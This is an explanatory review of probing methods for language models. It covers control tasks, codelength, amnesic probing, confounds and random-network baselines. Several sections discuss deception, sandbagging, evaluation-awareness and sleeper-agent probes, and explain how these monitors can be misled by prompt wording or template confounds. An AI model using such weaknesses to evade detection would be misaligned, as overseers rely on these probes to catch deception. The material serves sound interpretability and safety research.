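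$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy}_{\text{real}} - \text{accuracy}_{\text{control}}$$

These are the results for ELMo's first layer:

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Two hidden layers, 1,000 units each | 97.3% | 93.2% | 4.2 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

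The large multilayer probes beat the linear one by 0.1 points on the real tags and by more than 20 on the random ones, so their advantage on the real tags may come from extra capacity. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training and was the most popular way to constrain probes, didn't help here. Reducing the hidden layer to ten units did help, and accuracy on the real tags barely fell.

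Choosing the most selective probe can also mean missing information that the representation contains. On the harder task of finding the word that each word depends on grammatically, a probe with one hidden layer scored 92.3 per cent and a simpler bilinear probe scored 89.0 per cent. The hidden-layer probe's selectivity was −0.7, but Hewitt and Liang still think that the bilinear probe misses some of ELMo's information about sentence structure.

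### Which ELMo layer is better?

Several earlier studies found that probes read parts of speech more accurately from ELMo's first layer than from its second. Hewitt and Liang's linear probe was also more accurate on the first layer, at 97.2 per cent against 96.6, but its selectivity was higher on the second, at 31.4 against 26.0. They suggest that a probe can identify the word more easily from the first layer, because it is closer to the input, and use the word's identity as a shortcut.

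Accuracy on the random tags was 71.2 per cent at the first layer and 65.2 per cent at the second, so the second layer is more selective only because words are harder to recognise there. This weakens the case for the first layer but does not show that the second represents parts of speech better.

The accuracy gap between two layers may reverse with a new seed. In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, Voita and Titov (2020) trained a larger probe on both layers with five seeds. With one seed, accuracy was higher on the first layer (97.48 against 97.31 per cent), and with another it was lower (97.38 against 97.48).

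### Counting bits instead of errors

Voita and Titov propose measuring how many bits it takes to communicate the labels to someone who already has the activations. Suppose Alice has the activations and their labels, Bob has only the activations, and Alice wants to send him the labels. If they share a probe that gives the correct label a probability $p$, sending that label takes $-\log_2 p$ bits. Sharing the probe also takes bits, and a more complicated probe takes more. The total, called the description length or codelength, is low only if the probe predicts the labels well and takes few bits to share.

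In their online version, Alice never sends the probe. She sends a first block of $t_1$ labels without any prediction. She and Bob then each train the same probe on those labels, use it to encode the next block, retrain on everything sent so far, and continue to the end. With $K$ possible labels and blocks ending at $t_1, t_2, \dots, t_S$, the codelength is

$$L = t_1 \log_2 K - \sum_{i=1}^{S-1} \log_2 p_{\theta_i}\big(y_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}} \mid x_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}}\big)$$

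where $\theta_i$ are the probe's weights after training on the first $t_i$ labels. Take eight labels with four possible values. The first two cost 2 bits each. If the probe then gives the correct label a probability of 0.5 for the next two and 0.9 for the last four, the total is 4 + 2 + 0.6, or 6.6 bits. A slower probe that is still guessing on the second block but then catches up needs 8.6 bits, although both end up equally accurate.

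The variational version charges for the probe's weights directly:

$$L = \mathrm{KL}(\beta \,\|\, \alpha) + \mathbb{E}_{\theta \sim \beta}\big[B(\theta)\big]$$

Alice and Bob agree beforehand on a distribution $\alpha$ over the weights, and training produces a distribution $\beta$. The KL term measures how much $\beta$ differs from $\alpha$, so weights that need precise values take more bits to send. $B(\theta)$ is the number of bits needed to send all the labels using a probe with weights $\theta$, and the formula averages it over $\beta$. The two versions gave similar results. The table shows the online codelengths for a probe with two hidden layers.

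| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, random tags | Kilobits, real tags | Kilobits, random tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word embeddings | 93.7% | 96.3% | 173 | 302 |
| First layer | 97.5% | 91.9% | 96 | 515 |
| Second layer | 97.3% | 89.4% | 115 | 717 |

The embeddings identify each word but contain no information about its context, so the probe was more accurate on the random tags than on the real ones. It still needed far more bits to encode the random tags. The first layer had a shorter codelength than the second for all five seeds.

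Voita and Titov also tested the embeddings with ten probe settings. Codelength correctly showed that the real tags are easier in all ten, while accuracy gave the wrong answer in eight. All ten probes were networks with one or two hidden layers, so the test doesn't show how the two measures compare on other kinds of probe. Researchers still use the codelength method, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes both versions of it as standard.

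### The argument for the strongest probe

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, argue that researchers should always use the most accurate probe they can train, however complex it is. In their view, the purpose of probing is to estimate the mutual information between a representation $R$ and a property $T$:

$$I(T;R) = H(T) - H(T \mid R)$$

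$H(T)$ is the uncertainty about the property before seeing the representation, and $H(T \mid R)$ is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. A probe's average loss $H_q(T \mid R)$ can't be lower than the uncertainty that remains, so every probe gives a lower bound:

$$I(T;R) \ge H(T) - H_q(T \mid R)$$

If the tags have 3 bits of uncertainty, a linear probe with a loss of 0.5 bits shows that the representation carries at least 2.5 bits about them. A multilayer probe with a loss of 0.4 bits shows that it carries at least 2.6. Both lower bounds are correct, and the multilayer probe's is closer to the true value. Pimentel and colleagues therefore see a false dichotomy in Hewitt and Liang's question of whether the representation encodes the property or the probe has learned the task.

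They accept the awkward consequence of this argument that mutual information can't rank the contextual layers of BERT, a 2018 language model from Google, just as it can't distinguish a file from an encrypted copy. BERT computes its activations from the sentence, so they can't contain more information about the tags than the sentence does. The activations don't contain less either if every word in every context gets a different one, which is almost certain. The same reasoning applies to each contextual layer, and even to an untrained network that gives every input a distinct activation.

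To get a more useful number, Pimentel and colleagues compare BERT with a control function $c$, which discards the context and keeps only the word:

$$G = I(T;R) - I(T;c(R))$$

For parts of speech, BERT's estimated gain over the control was positive in only five of 11 languages. For grammatical dependencies, it was positive in every language analysed, but was at most 12 per cent. Because the estimate is the difference between two probes' losses, it can be negative even though the true gain can't. A language with no measured gain may just have had a poor probe.

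### Where the positions conflict

Hewitt and Liang would reject a large probe that gains 0.1 points by memorising words, while Pimentel and colleagues would prefer it. They disagree because they want to measure different things. An auditor checking whether stored activations could leak a user's private information should use the strongest probe available, since an attacker would. But a strong probe is misleading when the question is whether the next layer could easily pick up the information, because one layer can do only limited computation. Most interpretability claims are of this second kind, so selectivity or codelength is the more relevant measure.

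The difference between their baselines matters less. *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) argues that controlling the labels and controlling the representations are equivalent if the control is random. *Pareto Probing* (2020) objects to relying on accuracy or simplicity alone, because researchers can easily game either one, and recommends optimising them together. Plotting accuracy against complexity would at least show how much a conclusion depends on the choice of probe.

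### Random labels also depend on the model

Hewitt and Liang reasoned that only the probe can learn the random tags. In *Probing via Prompting*, Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022) tested this by comparing GPT-2 small with a copy with randomly reset weights. If accuracy on the random tags depended only on the probe, it should have been the same for both models.

| Probe | Real tags, trained GPT-2 | Random tags, trained GPT-2 | Selectivity | Random tags, reset GPT-2 |
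|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 94.3% | 74.5% | 19.8 | 7.7% |
| Multilayer | 94.0% | 69.6% | 24.4 | 45.7% |
| Linear | 89.6% | 48.8% | 40.8 | 35.8% |

It fell for all three methods. Li and colleagues' prompting method has no separate classifier. It places trained artificial tokens before the text and has GPT-2 itself output the tag. On the reset model, this method did barely better on the real tags than always choosing the most common one, which suggests that it learns little by itself. However, it has the lowest selectivity of the three.

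In Hewitt and Liang's data, the model also affects accuracy on the random tags, but in the opposite direction. When they kept ELMo's trained word embeddings and replaced the layers above with untrained ones, the linear probe got 75.7 per cent of the random tags right, compared with 71.2 per cent for ELMo's trained first layer. The reset GPT-2 had lost its trained embeddings as well as its trained layers, which may explain why the direction differs. In both experiments, accuracy on the random tags reflects how easily a particular probe can recognise words in particular activations.

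Selectivity is most informative for comparing ordinary probes on the same activations. A difference in selectivity between layers or models could come from how they represent either the property or word identity. The prompting method is hard to compare with ordinary probes by selectivity because its extra tokens change the activations.

### Readable but unused

Even if we could measure perfectly what a probe can predict from a representation, we wouldn't know whether the model uses that information. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) compared models trained on tasks that required a property, such as verb tense, with models trained on tasks that didn't. Probes predicted the property about equally well in both cases.

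Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested for use by removing the property and checking whether the model's predictions got worse. For a property with two values and a linear probe with direction $w$, the removal is

$$\tilde{h} = h - \frac{h \cdot w}{\|w\|^2}\, w$$

If $h$ is (3, 1) and $w$ is (1, 1), the result is (1, −1), which has no component along $w$. The property might still be readable from another direction, so they trained a new probe on what was left and removed its direction too. They repeated this until a linear probe did no better than always guessing the most common label. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

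They applied this to the last layer of BERT, whose activations have 768 dimensions. BERT's word predictions were 94 per cent accurate with nothing removed.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word accuracy, property removed | Word accuracy, random directions removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical dependency | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, 45 tags | 89.5% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
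| Part of speech, 12 tags | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Named entity type | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

The probes predicted phrase boundaries well above the 59 per cent expected from always guessing the most common label, but removing phrase-boundary information did no harm. Removing part-of-speech information did far more damage than removing random directions. The result for dependencies is weak evidence, because removing them meant deleting 738 of 768 directions, which would leave BERT with almost no information whichever directions were chosen. Across the six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the damage done by removing the property, although six properties are too few to rule one out.

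BERT scored 94 per cent in this test because its input included the word it was predicting. When Elazar and colleagues hid the word, as in BERT's training, accuracy started at 57.7 per cent. Removing information about where phrases end lowered it to 56.2 per cent, while removing random directions lowered it to 57.3. BERT may therefore make slight use of phrase boundaries after all. Barez and colleagues add that unchanged performance after a removal doesn't prove that a model ignores the property, since it may hold the same information elsewhere or reach its answer in another way. The removal can also delete unrelated information.

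### A control task in 2026

Barez and colleagues recommend that probing studies report a control task, use the simplest adequate probe, test whether the model uses the probed property, and repeat the analysis across seeds and data splits. Zhang, Fang and Liang (2026) follow much of this advice in *Cosine Misleads*, a study of five versions of a vision-language model. The model produces a series of internal vectors, called latents, between processing an image and answering a question about it. Training rewards latents that resemble the relevant part of the image, on the assumption that the model will use them to answer.

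Zhang and colleagues used a linear probe to predict the answer (A, B, C or D) at two positions. In all five versions, the probe's selectivity was above 25 points at the state from which the model produces its answer and below 10 points at the latent that the model feeds back to itself. Setting the latents to zero, adding noise to them or swapping them for latents from another question never changed the model's accuracy by more than about four points, so the model seems to make little use of them.

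Their control task is weaker than Hewitt and Liang's. It assigns each question a random letter. Because no question occurs twice, memorising one question's letter doesn't help with any other. Even a very flexible probe should score about 25 per cent, so the control task can't reveal much about the probe's capacity.

The control task also assigns the four letters equally often, although 71 of the 191 correct answers are A. Always answering A would score 37 per cent. The latent probes scored between 32.5 and 41.9 per cent, which supports the conclusion that they extract very little information. But the weakest probe at the answer state scored 48.7 per cent, only 12 points above that baseline. Drawing the random letters in their real proportions, as Hewitt and Liang did with tags, would have made the selectivity figures more informative.

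### What remains when the probe is simple

A linear probe has less capacity than a multilayer one, but Hewitt and Liang's linear probe still learned 71 per cent of the random tags. It had 1,024 inputs and 45 possible tags, which gave it about 46,000 weights. Zhang and colleagues trained probes with 2,048 inputs on about 153 questions in each split. A linear probe with more inputs than training examples can fit almost any labelling of those examples. Testing on held-out examples normally reveals this overfitting, but not if the held-out examples repeat the words, names or templates used in training.

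A difference-of-means probe has even less freedom. It takes the average activation for each class and subtracts one from the other:

$$u = \mathbb{E}[h \mid \text{positive}] - \mathbb{E}[h \mid \text{negative}]$$

Training doesn't search for the direction that makes the fewest errors, so it can't adjust thousands of weights to fit a labelling. Accuracy on the training examples can still mislead when there are few of them. If the data are pure noise in 768 dimensions, with ten examples per class, the direction $u$ will almost certainly separate those 20 examples perfectly but do no better than chance on new ones.

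For simple probes tested on properly separate data, capacity is a minor worry, and the main question is what the probe's direction represents. The sleeper-agent detector of MacDiarmid and others uses a difference of means, computed from prompts such as a question about whether the model is doing something dangerous, followed by "yes" or "no". According to Barez and colleagues, MacDiarmid and others explain the detector's success by saying that triggered and ordinary activations lie so far apart that many directions separate them. Near-perfect detection therefore doesn't show that this direction represents danger.

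Control tasks can't show whether a probe detects the intended property or a confound, because random labels are unrelated to both. If every deceptive prompt in a dataset is also longer than the honest ones, a probe that detects only length will have high accuracy and high selectivity. Identifying the problem requires testing the probe on prompts where length doesn't predict deception.

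## Do probes hold up on other prompts and datasets?

### How a confound gets into a probe

A confound such as length is easy to miss because test examples randomly held out from the same dataset usually contain it too. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found a confound in a dataset of texts by people and by ChatGPT. The ChatGPT texts were more likely to end in a full stop, and the human texts in a space. One SAE feature that fires mainly on punctuation separated the two with an AUROC of 0.82, where 0.5 is guessing.

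Deception probes have a similar problem. Researchers often create the two classes by telling a model to be honest in some prompts and to deceive in others, so the probe can learn to recognise the instruction. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) found that 29 to 41 per cent of the "deceptive" examples in one such dataset might contain no deception, because the model had answered correctly anyway. For a 4-billion-parameter model, the probe scored 0.998 on successful lies and 0.999 on failed ones. This test can't distinguish a probe that detects an intention to deceive, which could be present even in a failed lie, from one that detects the wording of the prompt.

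### One concept, 36 wordings

In *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, Noël (2026) measured how much prompt wording affects probes for evaluation awareness, which is whether a model represents that someone is testing it. Researchers usually compute a difference-of-means direction from prompts that announce a test and prompts that describe ordinary use. They then compare models by how well this direction separates a standard set of test questions from real user requests.

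Noël wrote six introductions that announce a test and six that describe ordinary use, and put exactly the same tasks after each. Pairing them gave 36 directions per model. The score was

$$\max_{\ell}\,\big|\text{AUROC}_\ell - 0.5\big|$$

where $\ell$ is the layer. It keeps the best layer and ignores the sign, so an AUROC of 0.3 counts as much as one of 0.7.

These are the scores for four sizes of Qwen2.5 with three of the 36 pairs. All three use the same test introduction, which describes a trial that human supervisors are watching.

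| Introduction for ordinary use | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B | Correlation with log size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent partway through a job | 0.170 | 0.176 | 0.189 | 0.217 | +0.94 |
| Request from an app | 0.158 | 0.170 | 0.247 | 0.130 | −0.02 |
| Private everyday chat | 0.242 | 0.187 | 0.186 | 0.188 | −0.82 |

A researcher who used the first pair would conclude that larger models are more aware of being tested, while one who used the last would conclude the opposite. The correlation ranged from −0.99 to +0.94 across all 36 pairs and was positive for 21 of them. Two published studies had disagreed about its sign, and both results fall within this range.

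The correlation of −0.82 is based on only four models and comes almost entirely from the smallest one. When Noël recomputed the 36 slopes on separate halves of the test items, the two sets had a correlation of 0.78, so the trends were not only noise from the choice of items. Both positive and negative slopes also appeared on six sizes of Qwen3 and four of OLMo-2.

The directions themselves changed too. Across ten models, two directions from the same pair of introductions but different tasks had a cosine of 0.9995. Directions from different pairs averaged 0.375. A simple model explains why. Suppose an activation is the sum of a part $t_i$ from task $i$ and a part from the introduction, $e$ for a test and $u$ for ordinary use. The difference of means is then

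$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i (t_i + e) - \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (t_i + u) = e - u$$

The tasks cancel out, but all the differences between the introductions remain, including any mention of supervisors, apps or private chats. Adding more tasks can't remove these differences, and a single task already gave a direction with a cosine of 0.99 to the one from all the tasks. Only 27 per cent of the variance in the directions was common to all the pairs, while 40 per cent was specific to the test introduction and 32 per cent to the other one.

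Noël estimates that ranking models reliably would take about nine pairs of introductions, provided that the models differ as much as published scores suggest. The requirement is much higher, at 56 different test introductions, when the analysis treats the two kinds of introduction separately. Small processing differences among twelve versions of the pipeline, all consistent with the published description, accounted for more of the variance in scores than any other single factor.

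### What a meaningless direction scores

A direction with no information about testing can also get a high score. Noël's main control uses 204 pairs of prompts from one of the published studies, by Manek. If $a_i$ and $b_i$ are the activations for the two prompts in pair $i$, the control direction is

$$d(s) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i s_i\,(a_i - b_i)$$

where each $s_i$ is randomly +1 or −1. The prompts and the calculation stay the same, but the labels no longer mean anything. On four models, each with two ways of formatting the prompt, these directions averaged between 70 and 116 per cent of the published score. One model beat the control by two standard deviations with one format, and two different models did so with the other.

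The other control replaces the direction with random vectors that change from layer to layer about as gradually as Noël's real directions do. The real directions scored below this control in six of seven models, but below the shuffled-label control in only three. Noël relies more on the shuffled-label control because the random vectors vary too much between distant layers, which gives them more independent chances at a high maximum.

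Meaningless directions score well partly because the scoring set is easy to separate. Its test items are synthetic multiple-choice questions, and a classifier that sees only which words occur in each item reaches an AUROC of 0.993. These results don't show that models fail to represent that they are being tested. The other published study, by Chaudhary and others, found that scores rise with size across 15 models. The correlation between size and score fell only from 0.60 to 0.56 when Noël corrected for picking the best layer, but Noël couldn't test the result with other prompts.

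### Subtracting the surface difference

If a classifier that never sees the model can separate the two classes, an obvious remedy is to subtract its accuracy from the probe's. *Excess Separability* (Braun, 2026; not the Braun who studied end-to-end SAEs) shows why this is harder than it sounds. Braun tried to detect whether a model had trained on a benchmark's questions by probing for a difference between those questions and ones the model had not seen.

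Braun's text-only classifier uses word embeddings, character sequences, simple statistics such as length, and the probabilities that an unrelated model assigns to the text. On WikiMIA, a popular dataset that separates seen from unseen Wikipedia text by date, it was about 86 per cent accurate without using the model under study. On training and validation text from the Pile, a large public corpus, it was between 49 and 52 per cent accurate, which is chance level.

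In simulations with no contamination, subtracting the control's accuracy from the probe's gave false alarms in 3 per cent of cases when the control had 96 features and 99 per cent when it had 1,200. The larger control had more weights to learn from the same data, so it was less accurate (57 per cent, compared with 65 per cent for the smaller one), which made the probe look better by comparison.

Braun therefore tests how the probe's accuracy $A_\ell$ changes from layer to layer, using weights $w_\ell$ that add up to zero. The control's accuracy $A_{\text{text}}$ then cancels:

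$$\sum_\ell w_\ell\,(A_\ell - A_{\text{text}}) = \sum_\ell w_\ell A_\ell$$

But probes also detect surface differences better at some layers than at others, by up to 29 percentage points on WikiMIA. To correct for this, Braun splits the unseen items into two groups that differ on the surface, trains a probe to tell the groups apart, and subtracts that probe's layer profile.

The correction was noisy. Braun applied it to a model deliberately trained on 7 or 50 copies of each item in a random half of a benchmark. One of four tests was significant, with a p-value of 0.0075, but this rose to 0.0745 once the test allowed for the correction's variability. It is safer to make the sets comparable from the start. Braun requires that no one can guess an item's set from its text alone better than chance, and gives no verdict on WikiMIA because it fails this condition.

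### Probes for truth and deception

Goldowsky-Dill and others trained several deception probes in 2025 and released their datasets. In one dataset, a model plays characters who have a reason to lie or to tell the truth. Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, trained a probe on this role-play data with Llama 3.1 8B and tested it on three other datasets. The probe scored 0.87 and 0.71 on two datasets about insider trading, and 0.61 on one about sandbagging (deliberate underperformance).

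The activations contained enough information to support a better probe. Yoo and Skapars reduced them to the 100 directions along which the role-play activations vary most. Probes trained on the target datasets using only these directions scored between 0.87 and 0.95. A probe trained on role-play and restricted to about 15 of the directions reached 0.93 on the harder insider-trading set and 0.83 on sandbagging, although choosing those directions required labelled examples from the target set. The ordinary probe had apparently given too much weight to directions useful only for role-play.

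Perfect transfer can be misleading too. *Rift* (2026) reports that in Qwen2.5 1.5B, a probe trained on lies about one subject perfectly detected lies about other subjects. But all the subjects used the same template, and the paper warns that the probe may have learned the template.

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, separated the lie from the prompt. They asked Llama 3.3 70B factual questions, once as a helpful assistant and once as a character who rejects the facts, such as a flat-earther. In the original data, the system prompt alone reveals which answers are false. They then placed both the true and the false answer after the same character prompt.

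Another test used answers that were either true or followed the instruction, but not both. When asked for 7 + 6 in square brackets, for example, the model gives either "(13)", which is true but breaks the instruction, or "[11]", which is false but follows it. The table gives the AUROC for ranking true answers above false ones, so 0 means that the probe ranks every false answer above every true one.

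| Training data | Original prompts | Same character prompt | Obedience test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest or dishonest instructions | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Role-play | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.393 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| True and false replies to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| Simple facts, plain and negated | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| Simple facts plus forced false answers | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

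The probes in the top two rows come from Goldowsky-Dill and others. When a model outputs a falsehood after being asked for a fact, it also fails to follow the instruction, so a probe trained on such data can learn to detect failure to follow instructions.

Probes' scores when the model plays a character depend partly on how lying is defined. von Klinski and colleagues count an answer as a lie if it contradicts what the model says as an assistant, even if it fits the character. A probe that tracks the character's beliefs might still be useful for another purpose, but that defence doesn't apply to the arithmetic test.

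### Training sets that made probes transfer

The bottom row shows von Klinski and colleagues' own probe. They added training questions for which the system prompt requires the wrong answer, so that the true answer is both disobedient and unlikely. The probe's perfect score on the obedience test is therefore unsurprising, but its 0.976 with characters is more impressive because the training data contained none. Across Llama and two Gemma models, it never scored below 0.900 with characters. The probe trained on replies to the same prompt had the worst obedience score despite having the largest dataset, about 130,000 replies.

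Passing these tests doesn't rule out other confounds. On Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe was nearly perfect on the obedience test and two similar ones, but scored only 0.171 when both answers followed the same character prompt.

In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) found that in Llama 3.3 70B, a probe trained on any one of five kinds of truth (definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics) transferred well to the others. But the same probes scored only about 0.55 when the model changed its answer to agree with the user, or when the prompt told it to pretend to be dishonest, so that a true statement broke the instruction. The low score under the dishonesty prompt fits the obedience results.

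A single probe trained on all the datasets together worked well on each of them. This shows that a shared direction exists, but not that it would detect a new kind of lie, since every kind in the test was also in the training data. Chat training may have made probes transfer less well to new kinds of lie. In the base version of Llama 70B, probes trained on factual kinds of truth scored 0.74 on answers changed to please the user, compared with 0.62 in the chat version.

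How well a probe generalises also depends on the layer. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) found that probes trained on simple statements at layers 4 to 10 got negated statements almost entirely backwards, while probes in the middle layers generalised well. An early-layer probe would make this error if it had learned to detect whether "Paris" and "France" belong together, because they also do in "Paris is not in France".

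### Different directions, same predictions

*The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) reports that most pairs of truth probes had a cosine similarity below 0.5, and concludes that models represent truth differently for different tasks. The probes also mostly failed to transfer between tasks, but a low cosine alone would not have shown this, because probes with a low cosine can still give correlated scores. For example, the probes (1, 3) and (1, −3) have a cosine of −0.8. If the first number in the activations has a variance of 100, the second has a variance of 1, and the two are uncorrelated, the first number dominates both probes' scores, which then have a correlation of 0.83.

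Ying and colleagues use a version of the cosine that takes this into account:

$$\cos_\Sigma(w_A, w_B) = \frac{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_B}{\sqrt{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_A}\,\sqrt{w_B^\top \Sigma\, w_B}}$$

Here $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the test activations, which records how much each activation varies and how the activations vary together. The formula equals the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. It explained 98 per cent of the variance in how well probes transferred, compared with 56 per cent for the ordinary cosine. This is less surprising than it sounds, because agreeing with a nearly perfect probe trained on the target dataset is almost the same as being right. Training that probe requires labels from the target dataset, so the formula can't predict transfer to a dataset without labels.

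Agreement between predictions also depends on the data. If both numbers in the example had the same variance, the correlation would be −0.8. Two probes whose predictions agree on familiar prompts can therefore give conflicting predictions on new ones. For the same reason, Noël's average cosine of 0.375 is weaker evidence of a problem than the changes in the scores.

### Do SAE features make better probes?

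A probe built from SAE features might generalise better, because its inputs are supposed to be concepts instead of arbitrary numbers. Kantamneni and colleagues tested this on 113 datasets with Gemma 2 9B. For each dataset, they chose the SAE features whose average activation differed most between the classes, usually 16 or 128, and trained a logistic regression on them. They compared these probes with five standard classifiers trained on the model's ordinary activations.

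They tested whether a researcher would benefit from having SAE probes as an extra option. For each dataset, they picked the method with the best validation score, once with SAE probes among the candidates and once without, and recorded its test score. With plenty of data, an SAE probe had the best validation score on 14 of the 113 datasets, but adding SAE probes slightly lowered average test performance. Adding them gave no meaningful improvement when training examples were scarce (as few as two) or when classes were very unequal. Wrong labels make validation scores unreliable, so for that case they compared one SAE probe directly with logistic regression, and it did no better.

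The distribution-shift tests used eight datasets with altered test examples, such as translations or cartoon characters in place of historical figures. Logistic regression on ordinary activations generally did better than the SAE probe. In one task, detecting the phrase "living room", a single SAE feature scored 0.99 on English text but 0.64 on French text because it didn't fire on the French phrase at all. An SAE's features depend on its training text, so an SAE trained on different text might do better.

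Removing features whose descriptions looked irrelevant improved transfer by only 0.02 and 0.05 on two of the tasks. Yoo and Skapars had more success with a similar method. They had a language model choose 19 of their 100 directions based on descriptions, which raised the score on the harder insider-trading set from 0.71 to 0.88, but on sandbagging only from 0.61 to 0.66.

SAE features helped find faults in the datasets. One feature for ungrammatical text often conflicted with the labels in a grammar dataset, and many of those labels turned out to be wrong. On the mislabelled sentences, this feature was more accurate than logistic regression. But ordinary probes could reveal similar problems. For example, when Kantamneni and colleagues ran a logistic regression probe for ChatGPT text over 2.8 million tokens of other writing, it responded most strongly to punctuation.

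## Can these methods find a mechanism in a random network?

Testing a probe on new prompts exposes a confound only if the researcher thinks of the right prompts. A more general check is to run the whole analysis on a system that certainly lacks the mechanism. If the analysis still detects it, a positive result on the real system is weak evidence that the mechanism exists there.

### The dead salmon

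The best-known check of this kind comes from neuroscience. In 2009, Bennett and others put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis of the time found places in the salmon's brain that seemed to predict the emotional situations. A scan covers so many places that some will fit any pattern by chance, and the analysis didn't correct for the number of tests.

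*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a position paper that has since been revised, gives a similar example with a language model. It averages the activations of a copy of BERT with random weights over each of 300 sentences from film reviews. Some of the main directions of variation in these averages correlated with whether the review was positive (p < 0.05), and a simple probe also predicted sentiment better than chance.

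Correcting for the number of tests would probably remove the correlations, but the probe's result is harder to dismiss because a random network still gives a word such as "awful" a similar vector wherever it occurs. The probe can therefore learn which words go with bad reviews. This information is real, but it comes from the words rather than from anything BERT has learned.

The paper therefore proposes comparing the trained network with random networks instead of with guessing. If the method scores $T$ on the trained network and $T_1, \dots, T_B$ on $B$ random ones, the p-value is

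$$\hat{p} = \frac{1 + \#\{b : T_b \ge T\}}{B+1}$$

If 3 of 100 random networks score at least as high as the trained one, the p-value is 4/101, or about 0.04.

Much of the apparent evidence disappeared when each test used 100 random networks for comparison. Sentiment probes beat guessing by a wide margin at every layer of the trained BERT, but they were not significantly better than probes on random BERTs at any layer. Part-of-speech probes were significantly better than those on random BERTs only in the middle layers, and the effects were much smaller than in the comparison with guessing.

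A third test predicted the latitude and longitude of places from Pythia 160M's activations on their names. The random networks in this test kept the trained embeddings, which alone explained about 45 per cent of the variance in location. Random layers reduced this to about 38 per cent by the end of the network. The trained layers did slightly better than the random ones. In the final layers the gap was about 25 times the standard deviation among random networks, but that standard deviation was small, so the gap itself need not be large.

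The sentiment result doesn't show that BERT learned nothing about sentiment. Each probe had 768 inputs and only about 900 training sentences, so noise may have hidden a difference, and the gap tended to grow in later layers. The test also can't remove every false positive, although the paper claims it does when all the weights are random. At a threshold of 0.05, a random network mistaken for a trained one would still pass up to 5 per cent of the time at each layer.

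### Four kinds of failure

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* separates four problems that people often group together as fragility:

1. Estimation error is variation across seeds, samples and settings, including false positives from running many tests. The salmon is an example.
2. Misspecification means that even the best explanation of the permitted kind fits badly. A researcher who allows only one direction per concept will have this problem with days of the week, which lie around a loop.
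3. Non-identifiability means that several incompatible explanations fit equally well.
4. The last problem is a mismatch between what the researcher measures and what she claims, such as measuring that a probe can read a concept and claiming that the network computes it.

The random BERT combines the first and the last. Ordinary statistics can deal with estimation error, and comparisons with random networks can expose many mismatches, but neither resolves non-identifiability. Suppose a network copies its input to two nodes, A and B, and outputs "true" if either is true. A circuit with only A reproduces every output, and so does one with only B. Both are as small as possible, and comparing them with a random network gives no reason to prefer either.

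Interventions can distinguish the candidate circuits in this example. If the input is false and the researcher sets A to true, the network outputs "true", which the circuit with only B fails to predict. Only the circuit with both nodes predicts the result of every such intervention. In a large network, however, researchers don't know in advance which interventions will distinguish the candidates.

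### SAEs on random transformers

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied the same check to SAEs in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained TopK SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on three random versions of each:

- one with every weight matrix redrawn at random, keeping its original mean and variance
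- one with the same treatment but the trained embeddings left in place
- the model's actual starting weights, before any training

As a control, they also ran the trained model on noise. Every time a word occurred, they replaced its embedding with a new random vector, so "cat" never had the same vector twice.

For 100 features from each SAE, a language model wrote a description of what made the feature fire. It was then given texts with some tokens marked and judged from the description whether the marks were in the right places. On the largest Pythia model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control was near chance. Reconstruction measures were also broadly similar for the two versions. In the smallest models, the random versions scored noticeably lower, which agrees with an earlier study of one-layer transformers in which the scores differed between trained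 and random models.

The control's low score shows that these scores carry some information. They measure whether a feature responds consistently to the text, but not whether the model learned to compute it. They can also help compare features within one model. In GPT-2, Gerasimov and colleagues found about 4.5 times as many perfect description scores among stable features as among unstable ones.

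Heap and colleagues did find a measure that separated the trained models from the random ones. If a share $q_t$ of a feature's total activation falls on token $t$, its token entropy is

$$H = -\sum_t q_t \log_2 q_t$$

A feature that fires only on "the" has an entropy of 0 bits, and one that fires equally on four different tokens has an entropy of 2 bits. In trained models, entropy rose from layer to layer, as expected if later features are more abstract. In random models, it was generally lower and didn't rise in this way, because most features responded to one or a few tokens.

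High entropy alone doesn't show that a feature is abstract, since the noise control also had consistently high entropy. The feature would also need a good description. Heap and colleagues call entropy a preliminary measure, and they don't claim that SAEs find nothing extra in trained models.

### Matching any algorithm to any network

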